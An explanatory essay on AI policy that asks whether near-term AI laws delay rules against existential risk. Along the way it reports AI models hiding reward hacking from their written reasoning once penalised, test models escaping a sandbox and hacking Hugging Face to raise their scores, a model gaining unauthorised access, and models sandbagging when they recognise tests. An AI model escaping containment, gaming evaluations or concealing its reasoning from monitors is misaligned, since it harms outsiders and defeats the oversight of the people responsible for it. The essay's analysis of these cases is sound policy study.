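# Can AI rules aimed at nearer harms delay rules against existential risk?

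## What the argument claims and where it came from

Existential risk from AI, or x-risk, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away humanity's control of its future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways this could happen. People could misuse AI or have an accident with it, for instance if a small group used it to make a biological weapon. Or an AI system more capable than humans could pursue goals that conflict with human interests and resist being corrected or switched off. Experts disagree widely about how large the risk is. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known researchers in the field, hold very different views.

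Most AI legislation addresses concerns other than existential risk. US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). These bills address harms such as disinformation, biased decisions, loss of privacy, job loss, security threats and psychological harm. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by automated systems, Tennessee gave musicians rights over AI copies of their voices, and California's SB 243 addresses the psychological harm that chatbots can cause, especially to children.

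Laws like these are near-term rules, meaning AI laws or regulations that legislators adopt because of harms other than existential risk, whatever side effects they have on that risk. An x-risk rule is a law, regulation or treaty designed to stop or control the building of AI systems that could cause an existential catastrophe. Some people who fear such a catastrophe think near-term rules can backfire, meaning that they make x-risk rules later, weaker or less likely than they would otherwise have been.

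### Samin's post of 2023

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Later that year Mikhail Samin, who runs two small AI governance nonprofits, published *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* on the forum LessWrong. Samin wrote for people who shared his fear of extinction but lobbied for rules without mentioning it. They hoped to slow AI down a little, build legal frameworks that might be useful later, or get to know policymakers. He thought many of these efforts did more harm than good, though he described his reasoning as "handwavy models" plus some relevant experience.

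His main argument is a chain of four claims:

1. Legislators pass a rule for some reason other than extinction, such as bioterrorism or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety restrictions).
2. Companies solve the problem that the rule addresses.
3. They keep building more capable systems, because it still pays and the rule does not forbid it.
4. Advocates then ask for an amendment that covers extinction, and find it harder to get than the right rule would have been at the start.

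Samin expects legislators to start with the wrong reason for regulating AI, because governments usually deal with a technology's effects and rarely try to stop the technology. He guesses that politicians who tried to prevent technological progress have mostly lost, or their countries have. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) quotes a US Senate exchange from May 2023 that fits this expectation. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Altman had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then said, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," and called that his own biggest nightmare. One remark is weak evidence about a whole legislature, but it shows how easily a legislator can take a warning about extinction as a warning about something else.

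Samin did not think the rules that worried him were bad. His examples are making companies liable for the harm their models cause, denying the public access to models that people can jailbreak or that have enough biological knowledge to help develop new pathogens, and requiring models to be explainable. He calls the first two "great", but adds that "on their own, they don't prevent more advanced AI from being trained". They leave a coverage gap, meaning the dangerous activities that remain legal even when everyone complies.

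The last claim in the argument is that widening a law or a bill already under way is politically difficult. Advocates need policymakers to keep listening to them after the stage at which their advice counted. They have to convince policymakers of a further danger, quite unlike job loss or bioterrorism, and explain why they didn't mention it before. Then they have to persuade everyone else whose agreement is needed, many of whom will have backed the law for its stated purpose. Samin imagines lawmakers who accepted a short delay to the economic benefits of AI while companies fixed jailbreaks and bioweapons. Once the companies have done so, someone tells the lawmakers that their country still cannot have the benefits, for unrelated reasons, while the AI companies lobby on the other side. This is an example of lock-in, in which an early law becomes hard to replace because institutions, firms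 and voters have adapted to it.

Samin would be less worried about a rule that came with a robust mechanism for later turning it into a ban on dangerous training runs.

Even if the first three claims are all true, they show only that a near-term rule fails to prevent extinction, not that it obstructs anything. The charge of backfire rests on the fourth claim, which assumes that the right rule was available at the start. Samin believes it was. He thinks politicians and voters can follow the case for x-risk, and that it is far easier to explain the actual problem and get rules designed for it than to convert rules designed for something else. But if legislators in 2023 would otherwise have passed nothing, the comparison is between amending an existing law and writing a new one from scratch some years later, and it is much less obvious which is harder.

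A commenter under the post made a similar objection using invented numbers. The commenter assumed an 80% chance that AI advances slowly enough for societies to see alarming incidents and react, and a 20% chance that it does not. Modest rules now, with more to follow, would work half the time in the slow case and never in the fast one. Going straight for drastic rules would work 5% of the time in either case. The modest strategy would then have a 40% chance of success (0.8 × 0.5), and the drastic one 5%. Samin did not accept the set-up. He thought that an AI as good at hacking as the best humans, and much faster, would already be able to kill everyone, so there would be little time to build on early rules. He also thought that governments would respond to incidents alone by keeping AI away from criminals and investing in it themselves, and would not learn to fear the AI unless someone explained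 why they should. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure of one half assumes that modest rules lead to adequate ones, which Samin disputes.

He also gave two lesser reasons for caution. Talk of a dangerous technology can make governments, especially their intelligence services, want it. And advocates who make claims outside their expertise, for example about cybersecurity, may lose credibility when officials check with an expert.

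Samin has since changed his mind at least twice. The first note he added to the post links to a comment he wrote after talking to people who work in policy. In the comment he says he has shifted slightly and thinks it might be fine to raise other risks to get a meeting, and then to talk about existential risk as well. He also says that people in Washington confirmed several of the harms he had feared from clumsy outreach, and that with many policymakers it works better to arrive with a draft bill. In a second note he says that he has changed his mind further, and that the post and the comment are still useful but do not fully represent his views. He does not list which views he has dropped, so the post can't be taken as his present position.

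Samin has not become any less worried about AI. On his website, he puts the chance that AI kills literally everyone at 70–85% and writes that governments must be able to make sure nobody builds superhuman AI before people know how to do it safely. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, he faults the AI company Anthropic for lobbying against regulation and for giving little support to SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. It would not have banned superhuman AI, so Samin seems willing to back partial rules when they are aimed at catastrophe.

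Related worries had appeared on the forum by early July 2023. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is a set of short fictional stories. In one, a safety researcher wants to study a new model's unexplored abilities, but her manager makes her work on its trouble recognizing people with facial tattoos and piercings. A regulator will not approve the launch otherwise, under regulations that date from before a crucial technical advance. *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* contains a prediction that companies will pass off dangerous new models as small updates of old ones to avoid recertification, with the Boeing 737 MAX 8 as the precedent. These complaints are mostly about the effects of a bad rule while it is in force, whereas Samin's post is more about how a bad rule affects the next one.

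Not everyone who wants a pause shares this concern. *Explaining the Joke*, a later defence of pausing AI, lists using a wrong rationale among the things that supposedly backfire. Its author grants that the logic might hold in extreme cases but doubts that it applies to campaigning for a pause.

### Little effect, wasted effort and backfire

People who call near-term rules useless or harmful may mean any of three things, which Michael Dickens (2026) considers separately in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* Dickens wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. The "weak" regulations he discusses include light rules aimed at catastrophe as well as near-term rules.

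One complaint is that such rules do little to prevent extinction. Dickens mostly agrees. He thinks mandatory safety tests have a small chance of catching a catastrophic problem, but that an AI smart enough to kill everyone is also smart enough to fool the tests.

Another argument is that these rules use up effort that could go to stronger ones. He agrees in general but makes an exception for support that takes little effort. Two state laws of 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Neither bill was competing with a stronger one, so an organisation lost very little by issuing a statement in favour.

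Dickens's third complaint is what he calls regulation fatigue, the reaction "we already have these rules in place, why do we need more?" It is the only one of the three that describes weak rules backfiring. He finds the evidence unclear on whether this happens, and despite his first two complaints, he is on the whole happy when weak regulations become law.

To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose that without a child-safety law there is a 10% chance of an adequate x-risk rule before anyone builds an AI system that could cause an existential catastrophe. If the law leaves that chance at 10%, it has not backfired, however little it does to prevent extinction. If the law lowers the chance to 7%, it has backfired. If the law raises the chance to 12%, it has helped, even if nobody who voted for it had heard of x-risk. In symbols, with X for an adequate x-risk rule in time and N for the near-term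 rule, this form of backfire means that P(X | N) is lower than P(X | no N), with everything else held equal.

History doesn't show what would have happened without a given weak law. If a country passes a weak law and never follows it with a strong one, the weak law may have satisfied everybody, or there may never have been enough support for a strong one. Cases where strong regulation followed weak regulation are just as ambiguous because, as Dickens points out, a change in public attitudes may have caused both.

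A near-term rule that delays an x-risk rule by one year and dangerous AI by two leaves an extra year to act. It has backfired by the definition above, because the x-risk rule comes later, but the world may still be safer. Samin does not value delaying dangerous AI for its own sake. In a footnote to his post, he argues that a few more years of life for eight billion people count for much less than even a modest change in the chance that humanity survives, because so many future people are at stake. Readers who give less weight to future generations will care more about the delay.

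Other writers use "backfire" differently. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, objects to the strict rule itself, arguing that enforcing a global pause would take institutions so powerful that they would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* is a game-theory paper about product safety. In its model, one company builds a general-purpose AI and another adapts it for a particular market. A weak safety standard that binds only the second company can make the final product less safe. Neither work is about how passing one law affects the chances of passing the next.

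### Motive and content

Curl and Rozenshtein build their guide to AI policy around the difference between why legislators passed a law and what the law does. They ask what harm each measure addresses, how it works and which actor it binds, from chipmakers through model developers to the people who use the final product. As an example, they note that the media describe both Colorado's discrimination law and California's SB 53 as landmark AI legislation, although the first is about bias and the second is about catastrophic risks.

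The size of a law's coverage gap depends on what the law requires, whatever the stated reasons for passing it. A law passed to protect jobs could in principle cap the size of training runs, which would also hold back dangerous systems. A law presented as a way to prevent extinction could require only that companies publish their plans. Dickens considers the safety frameworks that AI companies already publish "woefully inadequate" to prevent human extinction, so a duty to publish them changes little by itself.

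The reasons legislators give in their speeches matter for what happens to a rule later. If they capped training runs to save jobs, they may lift the cap once unemployment falls. If they voted to stop jailbreaks, they may see no need for further rules once jailbreaks stop. A rule can have helpful content but a motive that makes it hard to keep or extend, and the reverse can also happen.

Bioweapons are a borderline case. Samin groups bioterrorism with job loss, separate from the existential danger, while Swoboda and colleagues include AI-made pathogens in one of their two paths to extinction. Politics blurs the line further. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* says AI-assisted pathogen development was "an attractive political hook to make AI risk tangible to policymakers". Samin would class a rule that makes developers remove dangerous biology from their training data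 as a near-term rule. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic could end humanity would class it as an existential-risk rule with a large gap, since it does nothing about an AI that acts against people on its own. Both can still agree to ask whether it makes rules on uncontrollable AI easier or harder to pass.

### Two arguments that sound similar

Tabarrok opposes almost every kind of AI regulation. He argues that governments have strong incentives to think short-term, compete militarily and favour small, well-organised groups, so even a very successful safety campaign could lead to laws that make things worse. He cites the US environmental laws of the 1970s, which now slow the construction of clean energy. His objection applies to x-risk rules as much as to near-term ones, whereas Samin wants governments to regulate AI more strictly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, replied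 to Tabarrok that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong but think having none would be even more dangerous. Kokotajlo wanted specific measures, and he too would not campaign for "more regulation of AI" in general. The first measure he wanted was a requirement that companies tell the public what their internal systems can do.

The other argument is nearly the reverse of Samin's. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from the harm AI does now. They blame a style of reasoning that multiplies a small probability of extinction by an enormous number of future people, so that no present harm can outweigh the risk.

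Swoboda and colleagues found this complaint largely unsupported. Attention to present harms had held steady or grown while talk of extinction spread, and Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in the same period that he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare go further and call the two kinds of risk mostly complementary, since many steps that address short-term harms are also first steps towards regulating advanced AI.

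If attention is not a fixed quantity, that weakens part of Samin's case too, because near-term rules need not crowd x-risk out of the debate. It doesn't affect his point about amendments, since a law can be hard to change even when everyone is paying attention. Newsom's record fits Samin's argument in one respect, because the near-term bills became law and the catastrophic-risk bill did not. But that alone doesn't show whether the near-term bills contributed to the other bill's failure.

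### How one rule could delay or speed up another

A near-term rule could delay rules against existential risk in several ways. Companies may fully comply while building more dangerous systems, so the law looks successful even though the gap in its coverage remains. Agencies and firms may settle into the first law's framework, though it is unclear whether this will happen in the European Union and China. Legislators may feel that they have dealt with AI, and voters may stop asking for more. In the United States, a federal child safety law could include preemption, which would cancel or forbid state laws, including stricter ones on other subjects. Rules that prevent accidents and job losses may also prevent warning shots, which are AI incidents short of catastrophe that are alarming enough to change policy. Campaigns about jobs and children may also lead the public to think that those issues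 are what AI policy is about.

Some of these routes can also help bring about rules against existential risk. A modest law can make legislators readier to accept a stricter one, and a campaign about jobs can bring in allies who would not have joined one about extinction. Near-term rules can also pay for expert staff, force companies to disclose what their systems do, and slow development enough to give legislators more time.

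## Rules that companies can meet while building more dangerous systems

In *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, Samin imagines lawmakers who come to believe that AI should not help people make bioweapons, that jailbreaks are unacceptable and that models must be explainable. They pass rules to match, and AI development seems to slow down. OpenAI then spends $2 billion on preventing jailbreaks in GPT-6 (still hypothetical in 2023), and Anthropic builds and sells a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. The companies keep training larger models because the rules allow it. They supervise these models through "scalable oversight", in which AI helps people check work they could not check alone. That system starts to pursue alien goals, and everyone soon dies.

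Nobody in this story breaks the law. The fixes for jailbreaks and bioweapons limit what people can get from a model, but the deaths are caused by an AI system pursuing its own goals. In a reply under the post, Samin says governments think of AIs as "powerful guns that can kill but also spill out money". A government that thinks this way will try to keep AIs away from criminals, but it won't worry about an AI that kills on its own unless someone explains that this could happen.

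The explainability rule fits the story less well. If companies could really explain what goes on inside their models, they would have a good chance of noticing alien goals in time. So the story makes sense only if companies can satisfy the rule with something weaker, such as explanations that look reasonable to an inspector but leave out what matters. Samin doesn't say how that would happen.

Some people might support a ban on jailbreakable models because they expect that no company will ever comply, which would make it a ban on advanced AI. Samin thinks it is a bad idea to bet the future on jailbreaks being impossible to solve. The ban in Samin's example also covers only public access, so a company that never solved the problem could still train the model and use it privately.

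### When a rule applies

A law can apply when a developer trains a model, uses it in-house or releases it, when someone puts the model to a particular use, or after the model has caused harm. Most product law concentrates on release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that this works for cars, toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger the customer, so a crash test or clinical trial before sale comes early enough.

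METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argues that powerful AI is different because possessing it or using it internally can endanger the public. Thieves could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and employees could misuse the model. An AI agent with its own goals could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it, and some of this could happen during training. A company can end the risks of using a model by switching it off, but the weights could be stolen for as long as they exist.

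Training and internal use therefore matter most for a system that escapes human control. A rule that applies at release helps only if the system behaves well inside the company and becomes dangerous later, perhaps because it gains millions of users and access to more computers. Rules on particular uses, such as hiring or therapy, apply even later. Liability can cover harm from any stage, but courts act only after the harm has happened, so liability could not be enforced after human extinction.

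Lawmakers may have good reason to regulate particular uses of AI rather than its training. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that interventions earlier in development are blunter. A limit on training restricts a model's harmless uses along with its harmful ones, while a rule about companion chatbots for children does not affect medical research. The narrower rule is better if a legislator cares only about children, and it looks inadequate only to someone who also fears what the developer might build.

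### What five kinds of rule leave uncovered

The table compares five kinds of near-term rule in a simple form. Actual statutes can combine several of them or go further.

| Rule | Misuse by people | Loss of control after release | Loss of control during training or internal use | What stays legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that people can jailbreak | Helps while the safeguards hold | Helps little, since a model can resist users' tricks and still pursue harmful goals | No effect | Training any model and using it privately |
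| Removal of dangerous biology from training data | Helps against bioweapons but not against hacking or fraud | Makes one kind of weapon harder for the system to develop | The same, if the in-house model also lacks the data | Training models of any size on everything else |
| Liability for harm | Rewards care where a court can trace the harm to the developer | Rewards care, up to the amount the company can pay | The same, if the harm reaches outsiders | Any risk the company is willing to take |
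| Job protection | No effect | Helps slightly if businesses hand fewer tasks to AI | No effect, unless it covers the developer's own staff | Building systems that could do every job |
| Child safety | Protects children but does not stop misuse aimed at adults | Little or no effect | No effect, since children do not use unreleased models | Almost everything that does not involve children |

Liability covers the widest range of harms. Its main weakness is that a company can't lose more in court than it is worth, so a company worth $1 trillion has the same financial reason to avoid an accident that causes $1 trillion in damage as one that kills everybody. But if a company had to pay for every smaller accident, it might adopt precautions that also made the largest ones less likely.

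Job protection laws could slow the development of more dangerous AI systems, depending on whose jobs they protect. AI companies increasingly use AI to do their own research and programming, which may speed up that development. A law would slow this down if it limited the replacement of office workers in general, including AI researchers, but not if it protected only lorry drivers or actors.

### Whether companies can fix the problem and carry on

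Samin's second and third claims are that companies will solve the problem a rule addresses and then keep building more capable systems. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company that releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, is a recent example. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, and it also tested a version that kept the material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

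The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score still rose by 47.7 percentage points from one model to the next. Without the removal it would have risen by 57.2, so the precaution took away about a sixth of the increase. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot also gave the model substantially more reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Finding flaws in software takes much the same skill as writing it, so a model that becomes a better programmer probably becomes a better hacker too, even without training in hacking.

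If a law had required Moonshot to remove cyberattack material from its training, Moonshot would have complied and still released a model more than twice as good at hacking as the last one. If the law had instead forbidden the release of any open model that solved more than half of the tasks, Moonshot would have had to find a better fix or keep the model to itself. Companies can meet a rule that prescribes a method without removing the danger much more easily than they can a rule that prescribes a result. This supports Samin's third claim more than his second, because Moonshot carried on without solving the problem.

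Biological knowledge seems easier to separate from a model's other abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted relearning the knowledge when trained further on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of such text. This comes close to the cheap fix that Samin imagined, but the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found by a search tool. That limitation matters more for AI agents that can search the web and read papers than for a chatbot that answers from memory.

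Companies have also made jailbreaks harder. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes separate AI filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts on an early version, testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that unlocked detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. A later version increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points and added about 24% to the cost of running the model. Participants in a public challenge still got past the filters soon afterwards. A law requiring reasonable safeguards would therefore cost a large company little, though one requiring complete resistance to jailbreaks might be impossible to meet.

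Filters like these don't change what a model would do without them. Google makes a similar distinction in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which discusses resistance to jailbreaks under safeguards against misuse and covers loss of control in a separate chapter.

### When a rule rewards what inspectors can see

An experiment in the same report bears on the explainability rule. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning.

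Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

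A regulator might require that a model's written reasoning contain no plans to cheat or deceive. The easiest way to comply would be to train the model until such plans stopped appearing there. The company would pass inspection, but the model would cheat at least as much as before, and both the company and the regulator would have lost a way to detect it. This would be worse than a rule that simply didn't cover dangerous systems, because a regulator who later wanted to control those systems would need the evidence that the training had removed.

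Google's result comes from one small run, though, and no law was involved. Lawmakers could write an explainability rule that avoided the problem, for instance by forbidding developers to penalise what models write in their reasoning. They could also require tests that compare a model's explanations with what it did. Either rule would make a model's goals harder to hide, which would help guard against loss of control even if lawmakers passed it to protect consumers.

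### Where precautions against misuse also prevent loss of control

Defenders of near-term rules can point out that many precautions work against both nearer harms and existential risk. Good security protects a model from thieves and makes it harder for the model to escape. By testing a model's hacking ability, a company can learn what criminals could do with it and whether it could break through its own restraints. Incident reports help regulators address both kinds of risk. METR recommends testing models before widespread internal use, securing the weights before developing anything more powerful, and monitoring what models do in-house. A government worried only about terrorists would have good reason to require all of these.

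OpenAI provided an example of the overlap in August 2026, when it said that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical threshold in the company's safety policy because the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. Samin's scenario leaves out the possibility that a test of one dangerous ability can hold up work on an unreleased system, as it did here. OpenAI was following its own policy, but a law could require the same.

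An incident a month earlier shows where the overlap ends. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company had put them in an isolated environment where they could reach only a service for downloading approved software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to break into other OpenAI systems and reach the internet. They worked out that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have material related to the test, and then broke into its systems and took information that improved their scores. Hugging Face noticed the attack and reported it to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

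*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, as saying that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had done what it was asked to do, by cheating. The models were not pursuing alien goals like those in Samin's story, so the incident is only weak evidence that an AI system will try to kill people. It is much better evidence that a system can do harm before its release. The attack harmed an outside company before OpenAI had finished its internal tests, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

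Security against people also differs somewhat from security against an AI system. A thief has to get in from outside, but the models were already inside, with permission to run code and a connection to at least one other service. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". The same employee said the company closely monitored agents on its Codex coding platform but did not, by default, monitor models undergoing evaluation, which ran on a separate system. A law requiring companies to monitor customers' accounts would not have required OpenAI to monitor those evaluations.

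Tests differ in a similar way. Testers push a model to do its best when they want to find out whether it can help someone make a weapon. To find out whether it would resist its developers, they need to know what it does when it believes nobody is checking, and a capable model may recognise the test. Recognising the test can also spoil tests for misuse, and Google's assessment of chemical and biological risks has a section on whether the model knew it was being tested and underperformed on purpose.

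Incident reporting rules have failed to cover loss of control simply because their thresholds are too high. Booth writes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but no law required it to. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, and that the final version did not, after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Both laws are aimed at catastrophic risk, so this kind of gap can appear even when legislators have the right motive, and following Samin's advice to explain the real danger would not by itself have closed it.

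The safeguards against misuse made the incident harder to handle in one respect. According to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with American AI models, but their guardrails blocked the work, so the company turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A filter that blocks discussion of hacking can obstruct the victim of an attack as well as the attacker. A strict jailbreak law that made companies filter more would worsen this problem unless it made an exception for trusted defenders.

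### Models that never leave the company

Internal use means a developer's use of its own AI system before or without releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this can be riskier than a public release. Companies often give their staff "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal system may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code and plays a very active role in designing its next model.

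Outsiders see very little of a model that stays inside the company. After a public release, customers complain, researchers run experiments and journalists write about what they find. Without a release, regulators have none of this evidence and depend on what the company tells them.

Of the four sets of rules that Kwon and Casper compare, the weakest on this point is a US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, even though it mentions loss-of-control scenarios and scheming by AI systems. The bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and forbid them to deploy a system that had not gone through the evaluation programme. But it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover a system used only inside the company. A company could also withhold the code, data and weights of an unreleased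 system for years, and officials might never learn that there was anything to request.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act address companies' internal use of their own models. Large developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risks from it, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send regulators confidential summaries every three months. The laws require a review before a company uses a model "extensively" in-house, but they don't define the word. The company also decides which changes to a model are big enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains a little every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to report. The EU's AI Act probably covers most internal use too, but it has an exemption for scientific research, and nobody has yet tested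 the limits of that exemption.

The state laws give regulators some power, but mostly to enforce what companies have promised. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3 Codex. SB 53 makes such commitments legally binding, so a company can reduce its obligations by promising less. Booth found no law that sets standards for the security of internal systems.

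### Whether strict release rules drive AI indoors

If release is heavily regulated and internal use is not, a company has a reason to keep its best models to itself. Leicht writes in *Seductive Salience* that most heavy-handed rules for the most advanced AI "quickly push deployment into labs" and leave democracies with less influence over developers. This is his opinion, in an essay mainly about public attention to AI, and he gives no examples.

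Without the release rule, the company trains a model if the income from customers plus the value of using the model in-house is greater than the cost of training it. If meeting the rule would cost more than the income from customers, the company won't release the model. It will still train the model if the in-house value alone is greater than the training cost.

Suppose training a model costs $5 billion, customers would pay $8 billion for it, and meeting the release rule would cost $9 billion, so the company wouldn't release it. If in-house use is worth $2 billion, training would lose $3 billion, so the company doesn't build the model, and the rule prevents a dangerous system as well as a release. If in-house use is worth $6 billion, the company makes $1 billion by building the model and using it only in-house. The public then faces less misuse, but the system exists, and fewer people know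 about it.

The effect of a strict release rule on training depends on how useful AI has become to its own developers. While companies earn their money mainly from sales, the rule also restrains training. As AI does more of the work of AI research, it becomes more useful to its developers and the restraint weakens. The restraint may not disappear, because a company with no customers must persuade investors to pay for the next model, and they may lose patience. But a company that kept a model in-house for a year could use it to build a better one.

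Companies had strong reasons to use models internally before any such rule existed. OpenAI named two models involved in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system it called "even more capable". Anthropic disclosed in April that Mythos, a model it was using internally, had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when the model emailed one of its researchers. Neither case shows a company hiding a model from release rules, but both show that a lot can go wrong with models used only internally. A rule that led companies to keep more models internal could therefore do a lot of harm.

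Lawmakers can reduce the incentive by applying the same duties to internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that companies report their internal models' capabilities, what they use the models for, their safety measures and who oversees them. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026, according to Goryachev, it asked California to go further than the law. The company called for monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

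Here the gap in an existing law became a reason to broaden the law, and OpenAI, one of the companies that Samin expected to resist, took the lead in asking for the change. But OpenAI has only asked, and it did so after an attack that embarrassed it. Even if California granted the whole request, OpenAI could keep training more capable models as long as it monitored and secured them.

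## How a first law shapes the next in the European Union and China

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to go further than SB 53, which was then less than a year old. Samin's argument depends on such requests usually failing, or at least taking more effort than passing the right law at the start. Political scientists use the term "path dependence" for the general pattern in which early choices make some later choices easier and others harder.

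### Why early laws last

A law starts with definitions. Companies use them to classify their products, contracts refer to them, and courts settle disputes about what they cover. Each ruling clarifies the definitions and guides later judges.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave an example in a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. The 1966 US Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government records. An official's questions to a chatbot can count as records, so young government staff ask them from personal accounts. The Act's definition of a record therefore affects how officials use AI, though nobody was thinking about that in 1966.

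A law also creates institutions. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to choose at least one authority to oversee the bodies that certify AI systems and at least one to police the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These authorities hire people who understand the problems the law was written for. Companies pay for compliance staff, audits and software, and then often prefer the law they know to a new one.

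None of this settles whether an early law makes a later one less likely. Suppose that with no AI law in place, a strict law would bring a government 100 units of benefit and cost 60 to pass and set up, a net gain of 40. Now suppose a weaker law already exists. It has dealt with part of the problem, so the strict law adds only 80 units of benefit. Companies and agencies must also change what they do, which adds a lock-in cost of 20. But the government already has staff and legal powers, which saves 30 of the original 60. The net gain is 80 − 20 − 30 = 30, so the weak law has made the strict one less attractive. If the existing staff and powers had saved 50, the net gain would have been 80 − 20 − 10 = 50, and the weak law would have made the strict one more attractive. The weak law makes the strict one less attractive only if the lock-in cost plus the 20 units of lost benefit exceeds the savings.

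James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), describe four ways that institutions such as laws change. In layering, legislators add new rules and leave the old text alone. In conversion, regulators and courts interpret the old text to cover new things. In displacement, a legislature replaces the law completely, which is hard because everyone who has adapted to the old one has a reason to object. In drift, the text stays the same while circumstances change. A rule that applies only when a model is released will drift if AI companies do more and more with models they never release.

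### Dean Ball's case for waiting

Ball thinks path dependence is a reason to wait before regulating AI. He told Wiblin that "regulation invites path dependency", and that people do not yet know enough about the technology or its economics to govern it. He thinks this even though he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% and considers AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat.

Ball's main example is open-source AI. If a few AI companies become enormously powerful, models that anyone can download and run may be an important check on them. A safety law that made such models impossible to publish could help create the concentration of power he fears most. He says he may be wrong and that open-source AI might turn out to be terrible. He thinks it is too early to tell, so it is also too early to pass a law that depends on the answer.

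Ball and Samin agree that a bad first law will last, but they disagree about which law would be bad. Samin wants a law aimed at AI that escapes human control. In Wiblin's summary of Ball's view, premature regulation could make mistakes permanent, such as focusing on rogue AI when the real issue is concentrated power. The theory of lock-in can't settle this disagreement, because it applies to every early law, including the one Samin wants.

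Waiting also creates path dependence. Ball worries about AI companies with a market value of $50 trillion, which would be much harder to regulate. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes the dilemma that it is hard to know what needs controlling while a technology is new and easy to control, and by the time people know, the technology is too entrenched to change easily. Ball says that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". That works for harms people survive, but no government could react after extinction, so it is a weak argument against rules on extinction risk.

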